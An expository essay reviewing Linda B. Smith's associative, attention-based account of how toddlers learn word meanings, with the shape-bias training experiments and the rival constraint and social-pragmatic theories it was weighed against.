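# Linda B. Smith's "associative crane" account of word learning and its critics

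## How learning names trains attention in Smith's account

Linda B. Smith, a developmental psychologist at Indiana University, argued in her 2000 chapter "Learning How to Learn Words: An Associative Crane" that toddlers become skilled word learners through ordinary attention, memory and association. Each name a child learns slightly changes what the child notices about things, which makes the next name easier to learn. Many of her colleagues thought she had left out something essential. Some held that children bring assumptions about word meaning with them, and others that children succeed because they grasp what a speaker is trying to talk about.

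Both sides were trying to solve a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine posed in 1960. A traveler who doesn't know the local language sees a speaker point at a passing rabbit and say "Gavagai!" The word might mean the rabbit, its tail, the softness of its fur, or a tail against green grass. More pointing won't show which meaning is right, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its tail and fur. A child learning a first language faces much the same problem. Yet, as Smith noted in a 1995 chapter, a two-year-old who sees one tractor and hears its name will probably recognize and name other tractors from then on. Children also develop this skill quickly. Golinkoff and Hirsh-Pasek (2000) report in *Becoming a Word Learner* that a twelve-month-old learns new words slowly and laboriously, while a twenty-month-old picks up about ten a day.

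Psychologists have offered three main explanations of how children learn what words mean. In Ellen Markman's constraint account, children start out with assumptions that rule out most possible meanings of a new word. Michael Tomasello, Nameera Akhtar and Paul Bloom defend a social-pragmatic account, in which a child learns a word by working out what the speaker intends to refer to. In Smith's attentional learning account, the experience of learning names teaches children which properties of an object to attend to when they hear a new name.

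Smith's chapter appeared alongside competing accounts of word learning in *Becoming a word learner* (2000), part of a series in which contributors argue their own theories as forcefully as they can. Lois Bloom presented an "intentionality model", Amanda Woodward wrote on constraints, Akhtar and Tomasello wrote on the social nature of words, and the editors, with George Hollich, argued that children combine several kinds of cue. In the book's closing exchange, Smith titled her reply "Avoiding Associations When It's Behaviorism You Really Hate". Behaviorism, which tried to explain conduct through stimulus and response without reference to the mind, had been out of favor for decades, and Smith evidently thought its bad reputation was keeping her from getting a fair hearing.

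The crane in Smith's title is a lifting machine that people build from ordinary parts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had used the same image in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he contrasted cranes with "skyhooks", which hang from nothing and lift by miracle. Smith's title fits this contrast well, since she would see built-in knowledge of word meaning as a skyhook, but it is uncertain whether she took the word from Dennett. *Building a crane to the vocabulary spurt* (2013), a blogger's summary of the chapter, treats it as her own term. In that summary, the ordinary parts are a child's first words. Children notice patterns among them, turn the patterns into templates, and apply the templates to the words that come next.

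### How a phrase comes to direct attention

Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2010), in *Knowledge as Process*, describe the mechanism in detail. They build on cued attention, a well-documented effect in adults. When a cue has appeared with a property in the past, it automatically draws attention to that property, and people then detect the property faster and learn more about it. For instance, adults searching a crowded display find a target sooner if the same arrangement has appeared before. Often one earlier exposure is enough, and they don't notice the repetition.

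Toddlers get many chances for this kind of learning when they hear objects named. A parent holds up a cup and says "This is a cup", and later says the same of a taller cup in another color. The parent also uses the phrase for balls and spoons. In each case, things that share a name also share a shape, while their colors and materials vary. "This is a ___" therefore becomes a good predictor that shape will matter, and in time the phrase alone draws the child's attention to shape, even when the object and its name are both new.

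A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Smith's own model, shows how this learning could proceed. Suppose the association between the phrase and attention to shape has a strength V, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each naming event adds 0.2(1 − V), a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from zero, V reaches 0.2 after one event, 0.36 after two, 0.49 after three, 0.59 after four and 0.67 after five, so the early events strengthen the association most.

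The formula is a simple case of Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 rule for conditioning. In the full rule, all the cues present share the remaining distance. Suppose that after the five naming events a second cue, such as a gesture, starts to accompany the phrase. Only 0.33 of the distance remains, so the gesture gains about 0.07 on its first appearance, compared with 0.2 for the phrase on its first. Psychologists call this blocking, because the established cue keeps the new one from gaining much strength. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida use such effects to argue that association is more than a count of what occurs together. A cue's strength depends on how well it predicts, the order in which the learner met the cues, and which other cues compete with it.

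If a phrase directs children's attention, a bright light should be able to weaken its effect. Smith, Susan Jones and Barbara Landau tested this in 1992. They named objects for children with either a noun phrase ("This is a riff") or an adjective phrase ("This is a riff one"), and they varied how eye-catching the colors were. With dull olive objects, children applied the new word to other objects of the same shape after both phrases. With glittery objects, they matched by shape after the noun phrase and by color after the adjective phrase. When the experimenters put the glittery objects under a spotlight, children often matched by color even after the noun phrase.

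A spotlight carries no information about what nouns mean, so a child reasoning about meaning would have had no reason to attend to it. The result makes more sense if learned cues and raw salience compete for a single focus of attention. A defender of built-in constraints can still answer that the light distracted children from something they knew. In 1996, Smith, Jones and Landau further developed the idea that learned cues direct attention automatically, comparing their effect to that of a flash or a loud bang. They pointed out that young children have uncertain voluntary control over what they attend to, so toddlers' skill at learning words is unlikely to come from deliberate strategy.

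Training can also strengthen the cues. English grammar distinguishes countable things ("a block") from stuff ("some wood"), and this distinction roughly matches the one between solid objects and substances. Japanese grammar makes no such systematic distinction. In 2005, Hanako Yoshida and Smith spent four weeks teaching Japanese-speaking children extra words that marked it. Compared with children whose training lacked those words, these children attended more to the shape of solid things and the material of nonsolid ones. The advantage held for objects they had never seen and, more tellingly, when the experimenters left the extra words out of the test. Learning the words had apparently strengthened the children's association between solidity and shape.

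Samuelson and Smith (2000), in *Grounding Development in Cognitive Processes*, argued that a child's apparent knowledge about words is the accumulated effect of many acts of perceiving and remembering, and need not involve a separate store of rules. In one of their examples, adults adjusted the color of one object until it matched another. The objects were letters and numbers, and the experimenter had made the letters redder on average without telling the participants. The adults came to judge letters as redder than numbers of exactly the same hue. Smith thinks that crediting a toddler with a belief that nouns name shapes is nearly as odd as crediting these adults with a belief that letters are red.

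### From first names to faster learning

Most of the evidence comes from the novel noun generalization task. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name ("This is the toma"), and asks which of several other objects has the same name. For a solid, lifeless object, children choose the one with the same shape even if its color and material differ, a tendency called the shape bias. But they extend names for nonsolid substances by material, and names for things with eyes or legs only to objects that match in several ways. The test objects usually have very plain shapes, and the right choice matches the named object's shape exactly. As *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out, the task therefore requires little ability to analyze complicated forms. It mainly tests whether the child treats shape as what determines an object's name.

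Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, proposed that children learn to attend to shape in four steps. First, a child repeatedly attaches names to particular objects, such as this ball and that cup. Second, the child makes a first-order generalization about each category: balls are round, and cups are cup-shaped. This lets the child recognize a new ball. Third, the child makes a higher-order generalization across categories, that things with the same name tend to have the same shape, whatever the name. The child can then hear a name once, for an unfamiliar kind of object, and extend it sensibly. Fourth, the child learns object names faster.

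The proposal requires that children's early nouns mostly name categories organized by shape. Otherwise, there would be no higher-order pattern linking names to shape for children to find. Larissa Samuelson and Smith had checked this in 1999 by asking adults to judge the first 300 or so nouns that children learn. Most named concrete artifacts, and the adults judged those categories to be well organized by shape. There are exceptions, but a child who extends a new noun to things of the same shape will usually be right.

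The timing also fits Smith's account, since children who know few nouns extend new names without much system and become more systematic as their vocabulary grows. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida pooled data on individual children from many of their laboratories' experiments. They found that the number of artifact names a child could say correlated at 0.60 with how often that child extended names for solid objects by shape. The correlation was 0.59 between substance names and choices by material, and 0.70 between animal names and choices by multiple similarities. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes a study that followed individual children over time while their parents kept diaries of new words. In that study, attention to shape also rose with the number of nouns the children knew.

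Correlations like these don't show what causes what. Learning nouns may produce the shape bias, or children who already favor shape may learn nouns faster. A third change, in memory or in interest in objects, might cause both. A study of autistic children leaves the same question open. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children* reports that typically developing children showed the bias from 20 months, while the autistic group as a whole did not show it even at 54 months. Within the autistic group, children with larger vocabularies had a stronger bias, and a stronger bias at the fourth visit was associated with a larger vocabulary later. Smith expects influence in both directions, so the pattern fits her account, but it would also fit several other theories. Distinguishing between them required experiments that changed what children learned and measured the effects.

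### The training experiments of 2002

Smith and her colleagues studied 16 children who were 17 months old, too young to show a reliable shape bias. Half of them came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with unfamiliar objects made of materials such as wood, sponge, fur and metal. Each of four made-up names, "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug", applied to two objects that had the same shape but differed in everything else. The experimenter played with each pair for five minutes and named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out a third object of a different shape, which matched one of the pair in color and the other in texture, said "Oh, that's not a zup," and put it away. The other eight children had no training and took only the tests.

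In the eighth week the experimenter held up a trained object, named it, and asked for another from a set of three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in color and one in texture. Trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and untrained children 36%, where guessing would give 33%. A harder test a week later used only new objects and new names. The trained children chose by shape 70% of the time, against 34% for the untrained, which suggests that learning four names had led them to expect object names in general to go with shape.

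The most surprising result was that trained children also learned more object names that nobody had taught in the laboratory. Parents filled in a standard checklist of early vocabulary in the first week and again in the eighth. Over that time, trained children gained 41.4 object names on average and untrained children 13.8. Smith and colleagues report these gains as increases of 256% and 78%, which imply that the groups started out nearly level, at roughly 16 and 18 object names. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they gained, as one would expect if the training had tuned attention to the shapes of objects rather than made the children more talkative in general.

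One worry was that parents who brought a child to seven sessions of naming games might also play naming games at home. Experiment 2 addressed this with 24 more children, in three groups of eight, who each attended six weekly sessions. One group received the original training. The second heard just as many names, but two of the four names went with objects of the same color and two with objects of the same texture. The third played with the original shape-matched objects and heard no names, only remarks such as "here is one, here is another".

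All three groups learned what they had been shown. On the trained categories, children who had heard names for shape-based categories chose by shape 66% of the time, and those who had played without names did so 62% of the time. The mixed-category children chose by the property that went with the name, either color or texture, 67% of the time. With new objects and new names, the children who had learned names for shape-based categories still chose by shape 65% of the time. Those who had played without names did so 32% of the time and the mixed-category children 34%, about what guessing would produce.

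Children in the no-name group had noticed the objects' shapes, and they used shape when they first heard names for those objects. They did not do the same with unfamiliar objects. This result matters for Smith's theory because it suggests that a child has to hear names paired with shapes several times before a new name will direct attention to shape.

The groups' vocabularies differed in the same way. Children who learned names for shape-based categories knew more object names than the mixed-category group by the fifth session, and more than the no-name group by the seventh. This weakens the explanation that eager parents produced the gains, because parents in the mixed-category group had watched just as much naming. Parents in the shape-based group may have started naming things by shape at home after watching the sessions, but their children would still have learned from names that go with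 shapes, at home as well as in the sessions.

Still, each percentage rests on only eight children making eight choices, and one or two early talkers in a group that small can considerably change an average of 41 new words. Parents supplied all the vocabulary counts, and they knew what their child had been doing every week. The key result also has the same test value, t(7) = 5.44, in both experiments, though the averages are 70% and 65%. That could be a coincidence or a copying error, but it would not change the conclusion, since both averages are well above chance.

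A deeper limit is that children may ordinarily acquire the bias in some other way, even though training can produce it. The laboratory categories were perfectly organized by shape, as real ones seldom are, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may have sped up learning. They also leave open whether children must already perceive shape as a separate property before this learning can begin. If so, children start with something like a constraint, but it is a constraint on perception and much weaker than Markman's assumptions about words. Smith and colleagues conclude only that built-in constraints on word meaning may not be needed.

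### Later attempts to train a bias

Lynn Perry, Samuelson and two colleagues used the method in 2010 with 18-month-old toddlers. They taught the children names for shape-based categories such as buckets, and varied how much the examples of each category differed. Healio's *Exposure to wider array of objects speeds word learning* (2010) reports that children who played with the more varied examples learned new words twice as fast as those who played with similar ones. They also learned when to disregard shape, and went by material for nonsolid substances, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure to More Diverse Objects Speeds Word Learning in Tots*. The finding supports the idea that the structure of early examples affects later learning. However, the study did not repeat the 2002 comparison, and its sample of 16 children was no larger.

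Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) ran a closer test in *Beyond the Shape of Things*. They kept the seven-week design and the age of 17 months but taught 12 children to name objects by what they do. A "kiv" cut Play-Doh, whatever its shape or color, and a "dax" picked up flowers with a magnet. Another 12 children played with the same objects without seeing their functions or hearing names. With new objects, new names and new functions, trained children chose by function 58% of the time. The others did so 40% of the time, which did not differ reliably from guessing. Children do not normally favor function until years later. So the higher-order generalization, the most distinctive step in Smith's model, also appeared in another laboratory, with a property much harder to see than shape.

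Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues did not find a clear vocabulary effect. Both groups learned many words over the two months, and the trained children's lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Smith and her colleagues had said in 2002 that laboratory training would help outside the laboratory only if it matched the way real categories work. Function often does match, since spoons, for example, are alike in both shape and use. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest instead that their untrained children, who already favored shape by the end of the study, may have benefited from that habit as much as the trained children did from attending to function. The untrained children in the 2002 study had shown no preference at about the same age. With groups this small, it is hard to know which set of untrained children was unusual, and the size of Smith's vocabulary effect depends on which it was.

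In 2002 Smith and her colleagues expected that children could learn any consistent organizing property, because the learning process is general. But an earlier attempt to teach 15- to 20-month-olds to extend names by material, with very similar training, had not worked. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest that infants learn only a bias that their everyday experience strongly supports, and few of the things they meet have names based on material. This explanation modifies Smith's account but still attributes the bias to experience. It also means that a few weeks of association cannot teach children just any expectation, and that the words they already know, or something else they bring to the training, limit what it can do.

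## Whether children follow the speaker's intent or what stands out

In the training experiments, the experimenter held up a toy and named it, so a child could hardly mistake which object she meant. The object is seldom so obvious in ordinary talk, where an adult may name something the child isn't looking at, something the adult is still searching for, or something that isn't in the room. The social-pragmatic account starts from these cases.

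In *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions* (1995), Tomasello and Akhtar describe language as "an inherently social phenomenon". In their view, people use words to direct one another's attention, and a child can learn a new word only by attending to the same thing as the adult who uses it. Tomasello argued in *The social-pragmatic theory of word learning* (2000) that this requires "flexible and powerful social-cognitive skills" rather than constraints that apply only to language.

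The evidence comes from experiments that make the referent increasingly hard to find. In 1994 Tomasello and a colleague had an adult say "Let's find the gazzer" to 24-month-olds and then search among five nameless objects. With some children she found the gazzer immediately and showed delight. With others she first picked up two wrong objects and rejected them with obvious disappointment. The two groups learned the word equally well, although children in the second group would have learned it wrongly by linking it to the next object they saw.

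In *Two-year-olds learn words for absent objects and actions*, Akhtar and Tomasello (1996) kept the object out of sight when children heard its name. Children first learned where several nameless objects were. The adult then used a new word to say she was going to find one of them, and went to the toy barn where it had been, but the barn was "locked". The children didn't see the object again until they had to pick it out from the others. They still learned its name as well as children who had seen it right after hearing the word. In a companion study, children learned a word for an action ("Let's meek Ernie") that the adult never performed, because she couldn't find Ernie. Akhtar and Tomasello concluded that early word learning doesn't require a word and its referent to appear together.

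The 1995 experiments were aimed at Markman's constraint account, which proposes, among other constraints, that children take a new word to name a whole object unless something indicates otherwise. An adult exclaimed "Modi!" just as a toy dropped down a chute or flew off a catapult, so the word could have named either the toy or the action. Some of the two-year-olds had already played with the toy in other ways, so only the action was new. Others had watched familiar objects go through the same action, so only the toy was new. Children learned "modi" as the name of whichever was new. This suggests that any preference for objects gives way easily. But Tomasello (1997), in *The Pragmatics of Word Learning*, wrote that such studies show that constraints are not sufficient for learning words, and leave open whether children need them.

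Paul Bloom agrees that children work out what speakers mean, but according to the publisher's description of his *How Children Learn the Meanings of Words*, they must also be able to form concepts, appreciate the structure of sentences, and learn and remember in general. Because these abilities all exist for other purposes, he sees no need for constraints specific to word learning. He also rejects the idea that children learn words by simple association. According to LINGUIST List's *Psycholinguistics*, a 2002 review of the book, his reasons include that people rarely say a word while its referent is in view and that animals that are good at forming associations are poor at learning words.

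Neither reason rules out Smith's account. Other animals differ from children in many ways besides their grasp of intentions, so their failure could have several causes. And children can remember an object that isn't in view. The children in the barn study already knew which toy belonged in the barn, and watching the adult walk to the barn may have been enough to bring that toy to mind. To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to have the speaker mean one object while the child's own attention and memory pointed to another.

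### Three versions of one experiment

In the first study of *The Role of Discourse Novelty in Early Word Learning* (Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello, 1996), 24-month-olds and two adults played with three nameless objects. These objects were then placed in a clear box with a fourth that nobody had played with. The adults looked at the box, showed excitement and used a new word. Compared with a control group, the children showed reliable learning of the word as the fourth object's name. But they may simply have been attracted to that object because it was new to them as well as to the adults.

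The second study removed that possibility. The children played with the fourth object while the adults were away, so when the adults returned and named it, it was new to them but not to the children. The children again learned its name. The object had discourse novelty, meaning that it was new to the conversation or to the speaker. Akhtar and colleagues concluded that two-year-olds know that adults talk about what is new, and that children this age judge what is new from the speaker's point of view.

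Samuelson and Smith saw another explanation, based on the fact that people remember an item better when it is out of place. Their example is the word "donkey", which is easy to forget in a list of animals and hard to forget in a list of foods. The children in the second study had met three objects with the adults and one without them, so the fourth object was out of place when the adults came back. It could have drawn the children's attention for that reason, even if they never thought about what the adults had or hadn't seen.

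If so, a change unrelated to the adults' knowledge should work as well. Samuelson and Smith (1998) tested this in *Memory and attention make smart word learning* with 48 children aged 18 to 28 months. They followed the original procedure, except that they set the fourth object apart by having the children meet it in a different part of the room. Their results were similar to those of Akhtar and colleagues. Samuelson and Smith took this as strong evidence that general processes of attention and memory, rather than knowledge of what others intend, may guide children's word learning.

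The experiment shows only that a child can find the referent after a change of place, even when the adult and the child have seen the same things. It doesn't show that children in the 1996 study ignored the difference when there was one. Bleijlevens, Contier and Behne call associative accounts the most parsimonious about what children must bring to the task, which makes them attractive, but parsimony helps us choose between theories only when both explain the results. And the change of place may have had more social meaning than Samuelson and Smith supposed. An adult who deliberately takes a toy to a special spot has singled it out, and a child may reasonably expect her to talk about it.

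Akhtar then tested this objection with Gil Diesendruck, Markson and another colleague in *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent* (2004). They reasoned that if any change that highlights an object is enough for children to learn its name, it shouldn't matter how the change comes about. The 72 two-year-olds they tested learned the word for the highlighted object when the change of context was intentional, but not when it was accidental or when the person who named the object didn't know what had happened before.

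These results count against the claim that any highlighting is enough. The accidental condition is weaker evidence, because an accident can also affect attention and memory. A child may look at the mishap or the adult's reaction instead of the toy, and so remember the toy less well. But accidents are surprising, so the toy may have stood out more than it did after a deliberate move, which would make the children's failure even harder for Smith to explain. Deciding between these readings requires measuring where the children looked or how well they remembered the toy in each condition.

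The uninformed speaker is a more serious problem for Smith. If the change of context had made the object stand out in the children's minds, it should have stood out no matter who was talking. Smith could answer that a different speaker might have failed to call the highlighted object to mind, since Samuelson and Smith had noted in 2000 that even a speaker's voice is part of the context that helps people remember. But if a change of context can explain both why children succeed and why they fail, the theory has to predict beforehand which changes will help and which will hurt. Neither Smith nor Samuelson appears to have published a direct reply to the 2004 study.

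In their 2000 paper, they had already taken a more conciliatory view, suggesting that ordinary attention and memory had led children to the right social interpretation. Adults and children perceive and remember in much the same way, so whatever catches an adult's eye will probably catch the child's too. A child who attends to what stands out will therefore often attend to what the speaker means. Over many such occasions, the child could learn how people's words relate to what they are looking at and doing. The social knowledge that Tomasello and Akhtar credit to two-year-olds would then come from shared attention.

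This version is compatible with the 2004 results, since two-year-olds have had plenty of time to learn about speakers. It also weakens the 1998 argument, which had offered general processes as an alternative to knowledge of other people's intentions. The disagreement is then about whether children understand something about intentions before they start learning words or acquire that understanding while learning them. Experiments with two-year-olds can't settle this, and the evidence from younger children is harder to interpret.

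### Words for hidden objects

Dare Baldwin published one of the best-known studies of younger children in 1993. A 20-month-old plays with one new object on the left side of a table and another on the right, twice each. The experimenter puts the objects into separate buckets on their own sides, looks into one bucket and says "Modi!" She takes the object out of the other bucket first, so the child sees the wrong object first after hearing the word. Later she puts both objects on a tray and asks for the modi. Sixty-seven percent of the time, children chose the object from the bucket she had looked into. Baldwin took this to show that they understood her gaze as a sign of what she meant.

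Samuelson, Kucker and Spencer, in *Moving Word Learning to a Novel Space*, attribute the result to memory for places. They describe a computer model that Samuelson, Smith and two colleagues published in 2011. It simulates groups of neurons, some responding to positions on the table and others to shapes, colors or words. When an object appears on the left, the model strengthens the links between that position and the object's shape and color. When the experimenter later looks to the left and says "Modi!", attention to that side reactivates the remembered shape and color, and the model links them to the word. The model requires information about where the experimenter is looking, but it does not represent her intention.

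Samuelson and colleagues tested the idea in 2011 with children aged 17 to 20 months. When they repeated Baldwin's procedure, children chose correctly 73% of the time. When each object changed sides the second time the children played with it, they chose at chance. The researchers argue that earlier positions shouldn't matter if children rely only on the speaker's intention at the moment of naming. But a child who understands that the speaker means the thing in the bucket still has to remember what is in it, and switching the objects could disrupt that memory under either account.

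Another of their experiments is harder to explain by saying that children follow the speaker's intent. Children saw each object four times on its own side of the table. The experimenter then put one object on the opposite side, pointed straight at it and named it. When she later asked for the object by name, children chose the one she had pointed at less often than chance. They tended to choose the object that used to be on that side, although it had been absent when she spoke. Children in a control condition, who had no earlier experience of the objects' positions, readily learned the name of the object she pointed at. Children's strong memories of where the objects had been evidently overrode a very clear signal of what the speaker meant.

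The researchers also tested whether any memorable cue would work as well as a place. They showed each object in the center of the table on a tray of its own color, then pointed at one of the empty trays and said "Modi!" Children chose between the objects at chance, though they put the objects back on the right trays 70% of the time. Samuelson and colleagues conclude that places have a special role because children look and reach toward them. A simpler possibility is that the children thought "modi" was the name of the tray. In an earlier experiment, the experimenter pointed at an empty spot on the table, where there was nothing else to name, and children linked the word to the object that used to be there.

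Children could also have used this kind of memory in the barn study, so learning a word for an absent object is weaker evidence against association than Akhtar and Tomasello supposed. Such learning rules out an association that needs the word and object to be present together, but Smith's account doesn't depend on one. Samuelson and colleagues also suggest, much as Samuelson and Smith did in 2000, that the space a child shares with an adult lets the child begin to understand the adult's intentions.

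### When gaze and intent come apart

Speakers usually look at what they mean, so a child who follows gaze automatically will behave the same as a child who understands why it matters. Erika Nurmsoo and Paul Bloom (2008), in *Preschoolers' Perspective Taking in Word Learning*, separated the two. A speaker and a child played with two new objects. While the speaker was away or had her back turned, an assistant put the objects behind a screen so that the child could see both but the speaker could see only one, through a window. The speaker then looked at the visible object and said either "There's the spoodle!" or "Where's the spoodle?" The question must refer to the object hidden from her, because she is looking at the other one.

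Each child had two trials with each wording, so guessing would give an average score of 1. When the speaker said "there", four-year-olds chose the visible object an average of 1.53 times, and a younger group, with an average age of 31 months, chose it 1.38 times. When she said "where", the four-year-olds chose the hidden object 1.41 times. The younger children scored 1.00, so as a group they favored neither the hidden object nor the visible one she was looking at. Since the objects and the gaze were the same with both wordings, attention to objects and gaze alone can't explain the difference. Smith could say that "where" is itself a learned cue to look for something out of sight.

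A second experiment tested whether children just choose a hidden object when they hear "where". This time both objects were out of the speaker's sight, but she had put one there herself, and the assistant had moved the other while she wasn't looking. When she asked "Where is the fendle?", children chose the object she hadn't seen moved, with averages of 1.72 out of 2 for the older group and 1.61 for the younger. When the assistant moved both objects, children had no reliable preference for the one moved last, so they weren't just choosing the object moved most recently. An explanation like Samuelson and Smith's is still possible, because the chosen object was also the only one moved in the speaker's absence. Excluding it would require a further condition with the same movements and a different question.

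Yurovsky and Frank (2017), in *Beyond naïve cue combination*, measured where younger children looked. They were testing a compromise between the two sides, that infants first rely on what is eye-catching and gradually learn to give more weight to social cues. Earlier results had seemed to fit this account. Ten-month-olds in one study ignored a speaker's gaze when another object was more attractive, while children of 19 and 24 months in another study learned the name of whatever the speaker looked at. But Houston-Price, Plunkett and Duffy, in *The use of social and salience cues in early word learning*, found that 15-month-olds could learn from a recorded face turning toward an image, and also when one image moved and the other stayed still.

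In Yurovsky and Frank's experiments, children watched videos of a woman sitting between two new toys. She turned to one and named it three times. When the toys were equally attractive, children in every age group from one to nearly four looked more at the toy she named than at the other, though they spent most of the time looking at her face. The researchers then made one toy more attractive and tested children up to two and a half. During naming, even the youngest followed her gaze to the dull toy as well as to the attractive one. In the later test, children of all ages tended to look at the attractive toy whether or not it was the right answer. When the dull toy was the right answer, no age group showed that it had learned the name.

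The attractive toy hardly affected children's attention while the woman was speaking, which is a problem for a theory in which infants attach words to whatever is most eye-catching. But children can follow someone's gaze without understanding her intention, and in Smith's theory gaze can become a learned cue. The results also support Smith's emphasis on general processes. Older children were better at looking away from the woman's face and at finding the named toy, and recognition of familiar words improved with age at about the same rate. Yurovsky and Frank therefore attribute the change with age to attention, memory and processing speed, rather than to children learning how much to trust social cues. They think word learning is social from the start, but that these general abilities limit what young children can do with social information.

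Attraction to novelty can affect children just as strongly when they choose objects by hand. Samuelson and colleagues describe a study in which 18-month-olds picked out familiar objects by name 94% of the time when only familiar objects were available. When a new object was among them, the children chose the requested familiar object only 30% of the time and mostly handed over the new one. Children of 24 months can usually resist this attraction when they know the other objects' names well. This age difference matters for the 1998 experiment because its participants were 18 to 28 months old, whereas Akhtar and colleagues had tested only 24-month-olds. Attraction to novelty could have led the youngest children, but not the oldest, to choose the object that stood out.

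To learn a word, children must also remember which object it names. In 2008, Jessica Horst and Samuelson found that 24-month-olds who had just chosen the right object for a new word showed no sign of remembering the pairing five minutes later. In a later study, 73% of children that age remembered if they had first played with the objects for two minutes without hearing any names. Children who correctly judge what a speaker means may therefore still fail to learn the word if they haven't had enough experience with the object to remember its name.

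## Whether the shape bias comes from attention or from knowledge of kinds

A child who has worked out which object a speaker means still has to decide what else the word applies to. If someone holds up a carrot and names it, the name might also cover parsnips, all vegetables, or anything long and pointed. Smith thinks past naming has trained the child to attend to shape. Many of her critics think the child expects the word to name a kind of thing, and that shape matters only because things of the same kind tend to have similar shapes.

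### What Markman's constraints rule out

In *Beyond Fast Mapping*, Carey (2011) argues that children could not learn words from examples unless something highly constrained their guesses about meaning, especially since they master over 6,000 words by age six. She treats the origin of these constraints as a further question.

Markman proposed three constraints on how children interpret new words. Under the whole-object assumption, children take a new word to name an entire object, such as a rabbit, rather than its tail, fur or hopping. Under the taxonomic assumption, they extend the word to things of the same kind rather than to things that go together, such as a rabbit and its burrow. Under mutual exclusivity, they take a new word to name something they have no name for yet, rather than as a second name for something familiar.

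Markman and a colleague tested the taxonomic assumption in 1984. They showed preschoolers an object, such as a cow, and asked them to find another one, offering a pig and some milk. Young children often group things that belong to the same event, such as a cow and milk. When the experimenters called the cow a "dax" in puppet language and asked for another dax, children chose the pig more often. But a pig also looks more like a cow than milk does, so the children may only have been matching by appearance.

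Mutual exclusivity is easiest to see when a cup and a whisk lie on a table and an adult asks for the "dax". A child who knows the word "cup" will usually hand over the whisk. Markman also used this constraint to explain how children learn words for parts and materials. Children who already have a name for the cup can take a new word for it as the name of its handle or its material.

Other accounts can explain the choice of the whisk. As the social-pragmatic account would suggest, the child may reason that a speaker who wanted the cup would have said "cup". Or the strong link between the cup and its own name may make it harder to link the cup to a new name, much as one cue blocks another in conditioning. The youngest children may choose the whisk just because it is new, since they can prefer a novel object even when asked for a familiar one.

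The title of Woodward's chapter in the 2000 volume, "Constraining the Problem Space in Early Word Learning", describes a fairly modest role for constraints. Constraints reduce the number of meanings a child has to consider, and other evidence can decide among the rest. The "modi" experiments don't refute this version, because other evidence can override a starting assumption.

*Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* describes a rival approach, in which children needn't work out what a word means when they first hear it because they can gather evidence over many occasions. Comparing occasions would soon rule out the green grass behind the rabbit, but it would do much less to rule out the rabbit's fur, which is there whenever the rabbit is. The constraint account's strongest point is that something has to make whole objects better candidates than their parts.

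Smith's side had largely granted that children have a category of objects before they learn language. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, quote Landau, Jones and Smith as writing that their approach assumed this. The two groups still disagreed about shape.

### Shape as evidence of kind

Soja and colleagues argue that a noun such as "clock" picks out objects of the same kind, and that people go by shape in experiments because shape is often good evidence of kind. This view fits Markman's taxonomic assumption but doesn't depend on her other two assumptions. Soja and colleagues think children expect from the beginning that nouns name kinds, but their account of shape is also compatible with children learning this expectation.

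Soja and colleagues take their examples mostly from adult vocabulary. Oranges, bubbles and ball bearings are all round, yet they have different names, while clocks and telephones come in many shapes. In "horseshoe crab", the first word gives the shape and the second the kind. As evidence for shape, Landau, Jones and Smith had pointed out that people call a toy bear "a bear", and that Philadelphians call a hundred-foot statue of a clothespin "the clothespin". Soja and colleagues answer that these objects represent a bear and a clothespin. People also say "bear" of a rectangular painting of a bear's head, which isn't shaped like a bear.

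Vocabulary of this sort shows what words mean to people who have learned them, but not how a two-year-old first guesses at a meaning. Soja and colleagues also cite four-year-olds who said a piece of foam rubber that looked like a rock was a sponge, and five-year-olds who insisted that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus was still a porcupine. But these children were well past the age at which the shape bias appears. Soja and colleagues acknowledged that neither side yet had the evidence to settle the question.

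In 2003, Diesendruck and Paul Bloom tested whether the shape bias appears outside naming. Three-year-olds chose by shape when they heard a new name, and also when the experimenter asked only for an object of the same kind. The second result is hard for Smith to explain if the bias comes from links between names and shapes. She could answer that children have also heard words like "kind" used for same-shaped things, but she would need evidence that three-year-olds have heard this often enough.

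### Showing children what an object is for

Children who know what an object is for have a good reason to attend to the features that make it work. Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, tested whether three-year-olds and college students use this knowledge when they extend a name to new objects. They built strange objects from a large base with small parts attached. A "warb", for instance, was a chicken-wire cylinder with metal clips. One test object had the warb's clips on a different base, and another had different parts on the warb's base. Some participants judged whether each test object was a warb, and others judged whether it was like the warb.

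In the first experiment, the participants learned nothing about what the objects were for. Both age groups extended the names to objects with the same parts, but judged only exact copies to be alike. In the second, the experimenter demonstrated a use that depended either on the parts, such as holding pens in the clips, or on the base, such as looking through the cylinder like a telescope.

Adults followed the demonstrated use in both tasks, but children followed it only when judging similarity. After seeing a use for the base, children judged same-base objects to be like the original 75% of the time and same-parts objects 35% of the time. After seeing a use for the parts, the figures were 30% and 79%. In the naming task, children favored same-parts objects whichever use they had seen. After seeing a use for the base, they still extended the name to same-parts objects 75% of the time and to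 same-base objects 30% of the time.

These children had understood the demonstrations. They tried out the demonstrated use on objects with the right base or parts about 90% of the time, including objects they had refused to call by the new name.

Perhaps the children firmly believed that small parts are what matter in a complicated device. To test this, Smith and colleagues put the same parts on much larger bases in the third experiment, and the children now extended names according to the base. They did the same in the fourth experiment, whether the demonstrated use involved the base or the parts. Making the base more noticeable had changed their naming, but showing them a function had not.

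Adults were more cautious with the larger objects, and one remarked, "There are just too many possibilities." Smith and colleagues suggest that young children may learn object names better than more thoughtful adults because the children settle on one property and can use the word immediately.

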